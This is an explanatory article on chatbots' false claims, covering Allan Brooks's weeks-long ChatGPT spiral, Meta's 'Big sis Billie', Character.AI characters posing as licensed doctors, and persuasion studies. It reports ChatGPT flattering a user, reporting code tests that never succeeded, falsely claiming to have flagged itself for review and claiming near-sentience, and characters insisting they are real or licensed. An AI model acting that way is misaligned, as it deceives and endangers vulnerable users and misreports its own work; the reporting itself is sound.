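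xAI now publishes Grok's instructions, which lets outsiders compare them before and after a change in its answers. Asking Grok is much less reliable. When X briefly suspended its account in August 2025, Grok told users that the cause was its comments about Gaza. Musk said that the suspension was "just a dumb error" and that Grok didn't know the reason for it.

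## Allan Brooks and ChatGPT: a false discovery built over three weeks

Microsoft limited Bing Chat to five turns per conversation in 2023 because long conversations tended to go wrong. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter near Toronto, had more than 5,000 exchanges with ChatGPT in about three weeks. For much of that time he believed that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics.

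Brooks gave his transcript to The New York Times, which published an investigation that August. DT Next reprinted it as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. Brooks had spent about 300 hours on the conversation and written 90,000 words, and ChatGPT had produced more than a million. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) adds an episode that the Times didn't mention and dates for the main turning points.

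### From pi to broken encryption

On May 6 Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, and that night he asked ChatGPT to explain the number. The answers were sensible at first. Then Brooks said that mathematics seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world", and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, considers this the turning point.

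The remark contained a false premise, because mathematicians have worked with four or more dimensions since the nineteenth century. ChatGPT could have explained that in a sentence, but it replied that describing such a world with 2D math was "both a limitation and a miracle".

Brooks then suggested that numbers might change over time. ChatGPT praised the idea, named it "chronoarithmics" and said within two days that it was worth patenting. Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence, after a running joke with his friends that he would get rich and hire a British butler by that name.

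Brooks wanted proof, and ChatGPT first wrote real programs to test the theory on encryption. When these made little progress, it reported successes that hadn't happened, including finding a way to break the encryption that protects global payments. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, told the Times that the work confused the technical meanings of words with their looser ones. Brooks hadn't finished high school and couldn't read the code, so he had no way to notice these problems.

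If the encryption really was broken, the world was in danger, so on May 15 Brooks began sending warnings drafted by ChatGPT to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and dozens of experts. Only one person engaged with him. ChatGPT attributed the silence to the seriousness of his findings, and on May 17 it told him that surveillance by a security agency was "now probable". He started checking through the curtains before he left the house. Over the following week, the supposed uses of the theory grew to include a levitation machine and a decoded message from space.

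### More than fifty reality checks

Brooks had doubts throughout and asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether his discovery was real. On the first night, he asked if he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT answered, "Not even remotely crazy." When he pointed out that he hadn't finished high school, it cited Leonardo da Vinci as an example of someone who had succeeded without much formal education.

On May 13 Brooks asked whether the chatbot was stuck in a "role-playing loop" and the discovery existed only inside their conversation. He was largely right, but ChatGPT replied that he was "deep in the woods of something real". Later his brother told him he seemed manic, with delusions of grandeur. According to Milton, ChatGPT responded with a long message that included a section on why he had no such delusions, and offered to help him write a simpler version of the story for his brother.

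Asking again didn't help because ChatGPT had no new evidence. Each time, it answered from a transcript full of its own statements that the discovery was real. Pandey and colleagues did catch made-up answers by repeating a question, but each of their attempts started from the same point, whereas Brooks's fiftieth question followed dozens of earlier reassurances.

### How another chatbot broke the belief

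Brooks used Google's Gemini at work, and he consulted it twice. According to Milton, he asked a leading question the first time. Gemini replied that if chronoarithmics were viable, he would be a modern-day Einstein. That answer may be literally true, but like GPT-5's reply about Jesse Jackson's birth name, it did not challenge the user's assumption, and Brooks took it as support.

On May 24 he opened a new Gemini chat, described the discovery as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He spent the next half hour pasting each chatbot's replies into the other. ChatGPT defended the theory at first, then admitted it was false and apologized at length.

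The Times attributes the second result to Gemini starting fresh and receiving the whole fantastic story in one message rather than piece by piece. The newspaper also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from Brooks's conversation, each under 20 messages long, and had them write the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, no matter where in the conversation they picked up. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, both affirmed his supposed breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

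So Google's chatbot could endorse the theory or reject it, depending on what came before the question. But the first Gemini chat suggests that starting a new chat wasn't enough, and that Brooks also had to ask a question to which "this is wrong" was a natural answer.

ChatGPT's confession was as unreliable as its praise. When Brooks demanded that it report itself, it said that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that OpenAI would review the conversation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the full transcript and found this so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that it had not. A promise to make things right is likely to follow an apology, and the model wrote one, much as Bing Chat had claimed to remember old conversations.

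Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff. Adler found that most of their replies were generic, and some gave advice about personalization settings.

### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy comes largely from a stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second program learns to predict their choices and scores new replies, and developers then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. Raters can reward agreement without meaning to. Toner told the Times that developers can easily overdo a chatbot's praise because people enjoy it.

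A small preference can have a large effect. Suppose that two replies are equally accurate but one flatters the user, and raters choose that one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In the standard mathematical version of this training, the chatbot's final odds of flattering the user are its original odds multiplied by

1.5<sup>1/β</sup>

where β (beta) sets how strongly the training holds the chatbot to its original behavior. If β is 0.1 and the chatbot was originally equally likely to give either reply, the final odds are 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58 to 1. The raters preferred flattery 60% of the time, but the chatbot would now use it 98% of the time. Real training only approximates this, and developers can push back by teaching raters to mark flattery down.

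In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that users complained, and the company withdrew it within days. Brooks asked about pi roughly a week later, so he was presumably talking to the version OpenAI considered more balanced.

Adler ran OpenAI's own classifiers, programs that label text automatically, on a stretch of more than 200 messages from the transcript. Milton reports that the classifiers labeled 86% of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement with Brooks and 91% as flattering him for being unique. An ordinary helpful conversation might also score fairly high on agreement, but such frequent flattery is harder to explain. Adler complains that OpenAI had tools that could detect this behavior but hadn't connected them to anything that would intervene.

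When pressed, models can also accept claims they can recognize as false. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes a test of five chatbots on 1,000 popular films and 1,000 novels. The researchers had each model write true and false statements about a work, asked it to judge them, and then pressed it to accept a false one. Gemini and DeepSeek did so nearly half the time. ChatGPT and Grok resisted more often, and Claude resisted most often.

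One of the nudges was "What about the scene with the Hitler reference?" Models often invented such a scene for films that have none, and included accurate details about Hitler. When the researchers pressed the point in a second message, agreement rose by 28%. A chatbot can therefore accept a false claim within a couple of messages, even about something as unemotional as the plot of *Good Will Hunting*.

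In that test, however, the user was pushing for the false claim. Brooks often questioned his own discovery, and a chatbot that merely agreed with him would have agreed with his doubts. ChatGPT may have reassured him because people who ask "Am I crazy?" usually hope to hear "no", which makes reassurance the flattering reply. It may also have done so because, by then, the transcript leaned strongly toward the discovery being real.

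### How each answer shapes the next

Toner called chatbots "improv machines", a comparison McGregor also made about Bing's Sydney. She said that after hours of talk about a revolutionary theory, it would be "pretty lame" if the chatbot continued the story by advising the user to get some sleep.

Ordinary conversations have a milder form of the same problem. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) use the term "context pollution" for cases where a model relies too heavily on its earlier replies and carries their errors forward. In one example, a user asked for a program that grouped data by one method and later asked for a different method. The model kept a setting that applied only to the first method, which introduced a bug. Without its earlier reply in the input, the model wrote the program correctly.

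They also gave four models real conversations on subjects such as math, coding and creative writing, with different parts of the history removed. Replacing the model's past replies with one-sentence summaries often worked as well as keeping the full replies, and sometimes better. Deleting the entire history made the answers much worse. A language model judged the answers, and the study wasn't about delusional conversations. But an invented success at codebreaking can presumably carry forward the way a wrong setting does, and a summary that recorded it as fact would carry it forward too.

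Starting a new chat within ChatGPT might not have helped Brooks much, because OpenAI had recently let it remember users' past conversations. The feature was on by default and was introduced in February 2025 according to the Times, or April according to Milton. Gemini had no record of Brooks's three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT.

### Chat logs from other users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Nine of the logs included a new pseudoscientific theory, such as one about faster-than-light travel. The researchers defined 28 behaviors and had a language model label every message for them. On a sample, the model's labels matched the majority human label 77.9% of the time.

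Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages, and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. When Brooks asked ChatGPT on May 18 whether it was self-aware, it answered that with him it was "the closest thing to sentience I've ever been".

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average as after other messages. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply involved may be more likely to send them.

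Nearly all the participants had volunteered through a survey about chatbot harm or through the Human Line Project, a support group that Brooks now helps run. The percentages describe conversations that went badly, so they can't be used to estimate how many conversations do. Without a comparison group, we also don't know how often chatbots flatter people who never develop a false belief.

### Have newer models improved?

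OpenAI said in August 2025 that it would remind users to take breaks during long sessions and improve how it detects emotional distress. GPT-5, released the same week as the Times investigation, was meant to be less sycophantic. The company later reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut inadequate responses to distressed users by 65 to 80%. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warned that companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them.

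Outside tests also found an improvement. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user with conspiracy theories, manic ideas or homemade science, and research assistants copied its messages into the ordinary ChatGPT website. Over 20-turn conversations, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behavior, weighted by severity, as GPT-5. GPT-5 still flattered users and rarely challenged them.

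They also repeated the conversations through the developers' API. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly there as on the website, while GPT-5 behaved slightly better. The Times tested Claude and Gemini through their APIs, so the consumer versions might have answered Brooks differently.

The most direct test of 2026 models uses real delusional conversations. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 users' chats, gave them to newer models and scored what each model wrote next. One group of behaviors included endorsing a delusion and claiming to be sentient. The rates for this group were:

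| Source of the replies | Delusion-related behavior |
|---|---|
| Original chats, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |

The first figure is high partly because the researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o's rate in the rerun is a fairer baseline, and GPT-5.4's rate is less than a third of that. But the older GPT-4 Turbo did better than GPT-4o, so OpenAI's models got worse before they improved.

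The length of the conversation still mattered. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. With GPT-5.4, 100 extra messages raised delusion-related behavior by about four percentage points after the researchers controlled for how often the earlier replies had shown it. So the chatbot's past mistakes don't seem to be the only reason long conversations go wrong.

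This method scores one reply at a time and then returns to the original transcript. Even a newer model that would have corrected Brooks on the first night is tested only after another model has already praised the theory. On the other hand, the test leaves out the memory features of real products, and those features could make the problem worse.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) studied whole conversations by sending 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, in November and December 2025. The messages came from a fictional user who was isolated, short of sleep and increasingly suspicious of technology. Four trained psychology students rated each reply.

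Four of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, never recognized in 30 days that the user might be ill. GPT-4o took until day 22. The two versions of GPT-5.1 raised the possibility on days 7 and 14, but neither suggested that the user take a break from the chatbot. Three Claude 4.5 models suggested a break on most days. The researchers think one of them, Haiku 4.5, was too quick, since it was already sending the user away on day 3, when the signs were mild.

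Each model had only one conversation, and the script stayed the same whatever the model answered. A real person might have calmed down after a good reply or left after a blunt one. That makes it hard to say whether Haiku's early warning would have protected someone or just sent them to a more agreeable chatbot.

Another approach is to adjust the chatbot's replies as a conversation develops. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that a chatbot amplified delusion much less when its replies took account of signs of delusion in the user's current language.

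### How much the chatbot caused

Experts disagree about Brooks's mental state. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features" and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without psychological problems. He had no history of mental illness. The therapist he began seeing that July told the Times he did not think Brooks was psychotic or clinically delusional.

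Moore and colleagues quote the standard psychiatric definition of delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change "in light of conflicting evidence". Brooks dismissed his brother's warning, but he kept looking for evidence against his theory and gave it up within an hour or so of finding some. Until then, most of the evidence he had was false and came from ChatGPT, which had told him that the tests succeeded.

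Several of Brooks's friends also believed in the discovery after seeing screenshots, though they hadn't lost sleep or spent 300 hours talking to ChatGPT. His best friend, Louis, told the Times that he was "a little bit jealous". People don't have to be mentally ill to believe a confident technical claim they can't check, although Brooks's exhaustion and isolation probably made it harder for him to stop.

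Other cases look more like illness. Milton describes Tom Millar, who already had post-traumatic stress disorder when ChatGPT called him a visionary physicist. He later spent time in a psychiatric ward and applied to be pope. Researchers quoted by Columbia Magazine have no reason to think chatbots alone can cause psychosis. They suspect the reported breakdowns involve people already close to serious illness. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has established a causal link.

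Case reports can't establish whether chatbots cause psychosis. More than a million people worldwide develop schizophrenia or a related disorder each year, and ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are about a seventh of the world's population. If those users are typical, roughly 150,000 of them would become ill each year even if chatbots had no effect, and many would have chat logs full of delusions.

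A user's vulnerability and the chatbot's behavior can also work together. Dohnány et al. describe a feedback loop in which the chatbot's tendencies and the user's biases strengthen each other, and the user becomes more isolated. Vasan similarly called the chatbot in Brooks's case an accelerant that turned a "little spark" into a fire. Even if only vulnerable people are at risk of psychosis, a company with more than a billion users certainly has a great many vulnerable users.

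### The lawsuits

Brooks sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2025. He alleges that they rushed GPT-4o to market and designed it to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". Besides damages, he wants warning labels, an independent monitor, and automatic alerts to a user's emergency contacts when a conversation shows signs of delusion or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI told Milton that Brooks's experience was "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and that it was improving how ChatGPT responds to distress.

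On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. Florida had sued in June. The eight states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

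The suits rely on consumer protection law and accuse the company of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety. This may be easier to prove than a claim that a chatbot made a particular person ill. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want civil penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT. Some also want limits on self-improving AI models unless developers can show that the models are aligned with human values.

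OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It said it would keep working with experts, and with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". It listed parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections as safeguards, but only the break reminders would have applied to Brooks, who was 47.

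## Character chatbots that say they are real people or doctors

Allan Brooks named ChatGPT Lawrence, but he knew it was a program. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, apparently believed that "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character Meta had created for Facebook Messenger, was a real woman in New York. In March 2025 he set out to visit her, fell on the way to the train and died. His family gave Reuters the transcript, and *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes its contents.

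### Big sis Billie

Meta introduced the first version of Billie in fall 2023 as one of 28 AI characters. It had the face of the model Kendall Jenner and played a supportive older sister. Meta deleted those characters within a year but left a variant of Billie, with a different picture, available in Messenger.

Wongbandue, whom his friends called Bue, had a stroke in 2017 and never fully regained his concentration. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had gotten lost in his own neighborhood. His first message to Billie was the single letter "T", apparently a typing error. His daughter, Julie, said that every message the chatbot sent after that was "incredibly flirty".

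The transcript is about a thousand words long. Bue first addressed Billie as his sister and invited her to visit. The chatbot asked whether he meant a "sisterly sleepover" or something more. He said he had had a stroke and was confused, but that he liked her. The chatbot soon said it had feelings "beyond just sisterly love", and when he suggested they meet first, it offered to come to New Jersey that weekend. He said he could visit her instead, and asked several times whether she was real.

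The chatbot told Bue, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where it lived, it gave him a door code and an address in New York, 123 Main Street, Apartment 404. Sample forms often use 123 Main Street as a placeholder address, and 404 is the error code for a missing web page. Bue packed a bag after getting the reply, though some people would have taken it as a joke.

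On March 25 his wife, Linda, tried to talk him out of the trip and hid his phone, and his son called the police. None of them knew the friend was a chatbot, and Linda suspected someone was luring him to the city to rob him. He left at 8:45 p.m. and fell near a parking lot at Rutgers University, injuring his head and neck. He died three days later.

The chatbot's claim to be real was only one cause of his fall, since he could have fallen on any walk in the dark. But he had no other reason to hurry to a train that night. He had asked the chatbot more than once whether it was real, and Julie thinks he would probably not have believed anyone was waiting for him if it hadn't said it was.

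Meta's rules allowed the chatbot's answer. Horwitz obtained an internal document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable behavior for Meta's chatbots, and it did not prohibit them from telling users they were real or proposing to meet. It also did not require accuracy, so a chatbot could say that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer by "poking the stomach with healing quartz crystals". Better testing might have made no difference, because a tester who followed these rules would have passed Billie's reply.

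After Reuters asked about the document, Meta removed passages that had permitted romantic role-play with children but kept those that allowed false information and romantic role-play with adults. Four months after Bue's death, a Reuters reporter found that Billie and other Meta characters still claimed to be real and suggested meeting in person. This time, Billie proposed a real rooftop bar near Penn Station.

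### Doctors with invented license numbers

Users of Character.AI have created more than 18 million characters, including some presented as health professionals. A Pennsylvania state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By April 17, 2026, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

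The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) gives the state's account of the conversation. The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could determine if medication would help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have trained at Imperial College London and practiced for seven years. It also said it was licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid license number.

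The state filed its complaint on May 1, 2026, accusing the company of practicing medicine unlawfully. Pennsylvania's law lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof that it injured anyone, so the state didn't have to find a patient whom Emilie had misled. The state also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continued. By early December there was no public sign of a ruling or a settlement.

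Smith (2026), an editor at the local news site Lehigh Daily, tried another Character.AI character, "Medical professional", on May 5, the day Pennsylvania announced its suit. The character described itself as a "trained, licensed mental health professional". Texas had already been investigating the company over characters that posed as mental health professionals, according to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*.

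Other companies' characters made the same kind of claim. The news organization Spotlight PA looked at 10 popular companion and role-playing chatbots for *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026). A reporter chose or created a doctor character, listed some symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania medical license numbers when asked. "Dr. Jenna", a Talkie character with more than 37,000 "connectors", said the symptoms might come from depression and gave its license number as 12345.

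### Why a sincere question gets an answer from the story

Kindroid explained to White that when a user asks a physician character for its license number, the model produces "plausible-sounding output that matches the role", just as it would invent a patient's history. The model has no access to the state's register of doctors.

A character's description becomes part of the text that the model continues. Emilie's description sets up a scene between a psychiatrist and her patient, and a doctor in such a scene will almost always say yes when asked whether she has a license. The investigator wanted to know about the chatbot, but nothing in the text distinguished his question from one the patient in the scene would ask.

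When users ask further questions, a character tends to add to its story. Emilie had already claimed a British education and registration, so it explained its supposed Pennsylvania license by mentioning "a stint in Philadelphia". Google's explanations of made-up proverbs similarly sometimes included an origin. The extra detail makes the claim more believable, so asking a follow-up question is a poor way to check it. Looking up the license number in the state's register would have exposed Emilie's claim at once.

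In one short test, a single instruction assigning a Replika character the role of doctor was enough to reverse its answer. When the reporter first asked whether it was a doctor, the character said it couldn't give advice and recommended seeing a health professional. After the reporter told the character that it was a doctor, it gave a false license number and added, "Let's focus on getting you feeling better, shall we?"

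Chatbots don't have to stay in character. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini didn't claim to have medical licenses in the same circumstances, according to White. Developers can train or instruct a model to step out of the story when a user asks about certain subjects, such as whether it is human or where it lives, just as an actor playing a doctor would if someone in the audience collapsed and asked for help. The model has only text to go on, but Bue had typed that he was confused after a stroke and kept asking whether Billie was real, which should have been enough to justify an honest answer.

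A company may hesitate to have its chatbot remind users that it is an AI, because the reminders interrupt the role-play. Two current or former Meta employees told Horwitz that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had complained in meetings that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Occasionally a user will ask "Are you real?" as a line in a story and get an unwanted reminder, but this seems a minor drawback, since the user can go back to the story.

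### Who takes the statement as fact

If someone is writing a hospital drama with Emilie, the license is part of the plot and nobody is misinformed. Many of the 45,500 interactions may have been like this. The state's complaint doesn't give the number, which would be hard to find out because a person pretending to be depressed and a depressed person hoping for free advice could type the same messages.

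The same claim becomes misinformation when a user believes it. Bue and the chatbot hardly ever shared a fiction. He didn't ask for role-play and never expressed a wish for romantic role-play. Other users may begin with a game and later ask a serious question without telling the chatbot that they are now serious. The investigator and the reporters knew the license numbers were suspect, so their tests show that characters make these claims, but not how many people believe them.

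A statement can also mislead people who never used the chatbot. For example, a user can ask for a false news bulletin and post the recording online, where listeners hear the bulletin without the request.

*Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports on a NewsGuard audit of how easily voice chatbots produce such recordings. NewsGuard tested ChatGPT Voice, Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+ on 20 false claims, using its usual neutral, leading and malicious prompts. In the malicious prompts, it asked for a script that narrated the claim as fact. Gemini repeated the false claims in 14 of 60 responses, ChatGPT in 13 and Alexa+ in none.

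The requests for scripts caused most of the failures. One of the two chatbots complied with nine of them (45%) and the other with ten (50%), though the article contradicts itself about which was which. That leaves three to five false responses from each chatbot to the other 40 prompts. So questions asked in good faith, including those with a mistaken assumption, got a false answer roughly one time in ten.

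In one script, ChatGPT greeted its "listeners" and reported that Algerian media had leaked a document about French preparations for war. The model was playing a newsreader, much as Emilie played a psychiatrist, and newsreaders normally present their stories as true. The script would not fool the person who requested it, but anyone who later heard it as a clip might believe it and pass it on in good faith. The audit didn't examine whether such clips circulate. People can also make them with voice-cloning tools, so a chatbot's refusal would not stop a determined propagandist.

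Amazon attributed Alexa+'s perfect score partly to its agreements with news organizations, including the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 local newspapers. NewsGuard likewise concludes that access to accurate news can prevent false claims. Such access may well help a chatbot recognize a falsehood, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot then refuses to perform it. Amazon also said it had built safeguards throughout the product. None of the three companies discloses much about its safeguards, so outsiders can't separate their effect from that of access to news.

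The subject mattered too. ChatGPT Voice repeated none of the health claims, but it repeated foreign disinformation in response to five of 15 prompts. OpenAI may have trained it more carefully on health. The age of the claims may instead explain the difference, since false claims about vaccines are old and familiar, while a rumor about the victims of a New Year's Day fire was only weeks old.

### Disclaimers

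Companies that offer character chatbots usually rely on disclaimers. Replika and Kindroid both told White that their products are not medical services, and Kindroid pointed to its terms of service. Character.AI displays prominent labels in its chats warning that what the characters say is fiction.

Bue's chat with Billie also had a disclaimer at the top that AI generated the messages and that some might be "inaccurate or inappropriate", but Billie's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" remained in small type under the character's name. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, appeared next to the character's profile picture. The chat was in the same inbox as Bue's messages from family and friends. Alison Lee, a former researcher at Meta, told Horwitz that chatbots seem more human when they are put in a place people think of as personal.

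Users also have to understand the label. When the family found the messages, Julie said, "Mom, it's an AI," and Linda answered, "It's a what?" Even a user who understands the label may give it less weight than a direct answer from the character, because the label is a general warning that appears before the user has asked anything. In Bue's case, the chatbot wrote "I'm REAL" in reply to the question he wanted answered.

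New York requires chatbots to disclose at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours after that, that they are not human. Meta's notice already appeared at the start, and a person could read Bue's whole transcript in about five minutes, so the rule might not have changed much for him. Pennsylvania's Senate passed a bill in March 2026 that would require frequent reminders, but a House committee had not voted on it by June. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told White she wasn't convinced that disclaimers get through to people, who often look up symptoms with a chatbot as they would with a search engine.

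When a user sincerely asks whether a chatbot is a real person or a doctor, an honest answer would be more useful than another label, because it comes when the user has a doubt. Labels can still help people who understand them. But neither will help someone who later hears a clip of the conversation, unless the recording includes the warning.

### Age limits and bans

Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations in 2025. The company called this an extraordinary step and said it was more conservative than its competitors in many respects (Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). State attorneys general argued in an October 2026 court notice, described by Bot Mutiny, that the limit covered only users whom the company correctly identified as minors, that children could get around it, and that it didn't apply to a feature called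 Stories. They also noted that the limit was voluntary, so a new owner could remove it.

In March 2025, more than 2.1 million of the company's 21.6 million US accounts, about a tenth, had a declared age under 18. The states believe many more children are recorded as adults. Stricter age checks are worth having because they could keep some children out of sexual or violent conversations. They would not protect an adult who believes a chatbot's false claim to have a medical license, and they would not have helped Bue, who was 76.

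*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The attorneys general also want Character.AI's buyer to remove characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or lawyers. That would remove Emilie, along with some characters that people use only for stories. But Spotlight PA's reporter turned an ordinary Replika character into a doctor with one instruction, so a site would have to monitor what its characters claim as well as what their creators call them.

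### Character.AI after the bankruptcy

The states filed their notice on October 14, two days after Character.AI's parent company entered bankruptcy. They had been negotiating safety terms with the company but had not reached an agreement. They wanted a buyer to remove the characters that falsely claim to be professionals and to stop making misleading claims about whether the characters are human. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft sale contract included none of the states' nine conditions.

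Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a newly formed company, made the first bid for the app and its user data, offering $10 million. Character.AI had tried to conceal that the bidder's backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, but the judge required the name to be disclosed (*Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026)). Forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale over children's privacy.

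Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney is to pay $20 million for a license to some of Character.ai's technology and for certain legal claims. Users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories under the new owner. The sale excludes accounts of users under 18, but if the states are right that some users' ages are misclassified, some children's chats will probably be transferred anyway.

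The announcement says the buyer will maintain Character.AI's "high safety and privacy standards", but it doesn't mention characters that pose as doctors. The bankruptcy court scheduled hearings on the sale for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete it around December 31. After that, the new owner will decide whether characters like Emilie can keep claiming to have medical licenses, unless one of the courts imposes a limit first.

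## Experiments on how far chatbots' false claims persuade

The tests of Emilie and Dr. Jenna recorded what the characters claimed, but not whether anyone believed them. Researchers can measure belief by asking people how sure they are of a claim before and after they talk to a chatbot. In most such experiments so far, researchers told the chatbot to argue for a false claim. A chatbot that makes up the meaning of a proverb has no such instruction, so the results may not fully apply to it.

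### Talking people into a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 American adults. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each one to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. Participants could send up to ten messages, then rated their confidence again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

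The first study had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. The model's instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Average belief in the theory started at 55 points. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The difference in size could easily be due to chance, so the false side was about as persuasive on average as the true one.

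The true side did produce more large shifts in belief, moving 16% of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for the false side. Arguing for a theory mostly left people thinking it might have some truth to it, while arguing against it led a smaller number to largely abandon it.

OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. In the second study, 814 people talked to the ordinary GPT-4o, which argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where its instructions told it to. Belief rose by 11.9 points when GPT-4o was told to argue for the theory and fell by 12.9 points when it was told to argue against it. Few people moved nearly as far as one participant, who went from 49% to 99% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly released by aircraft, to control people's behavior, after a conversation full of invented evidence.

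Participants also liked the misleading chatbot better. In both studies they rated its arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information, and found it less adversarial. This may be partly because they had picked theories they half believed, so the other chatbot had to contradict them. (Costello and colleagues give the opposite result for the ratings in all four studies combined, without explaining the difference.)

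Everyone who had heard the false side then read a notice that the AI may have used false information. They also talked to a second chatbot, which had the transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. The chemtrails participant's belief fell from 99% to 10%.

The result is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually good. The correction came within minutes, addressed the exact claims the person had heard, and followed a notice that they had probably been misled. Someone who gets a false answer from an ordinary chatbot usually gets no correction.

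### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third study, with 818 people, the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o that it must "always use accurate and truthful arguments". Belief now rose by only 4.6 points when the model argued for a conspiracy theory. It still fell by 11.0 points when the model argued against one, which was not a significantly smaller drop than before. The share of false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9% when the model argued for a conspiracy theory, and from 4.5% to 4.0% when it argued against one.

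In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it made no real attempt, often because it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, which accounts for some of the improvement. When the model did argue for the theory, it was still 64% as effective as ordinary GPT-4o without the instruction.

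A chatbot can mislead people with mostly accurate statements. In the most accurate quarter of the pro-conspiracy conversations, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first study, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression. A chatbot can also do this by accident, as GPT-5 did when someone asked about the late Jesse Jackson and it correctly gave the birth name of his son, Jesse Jackson Jr.

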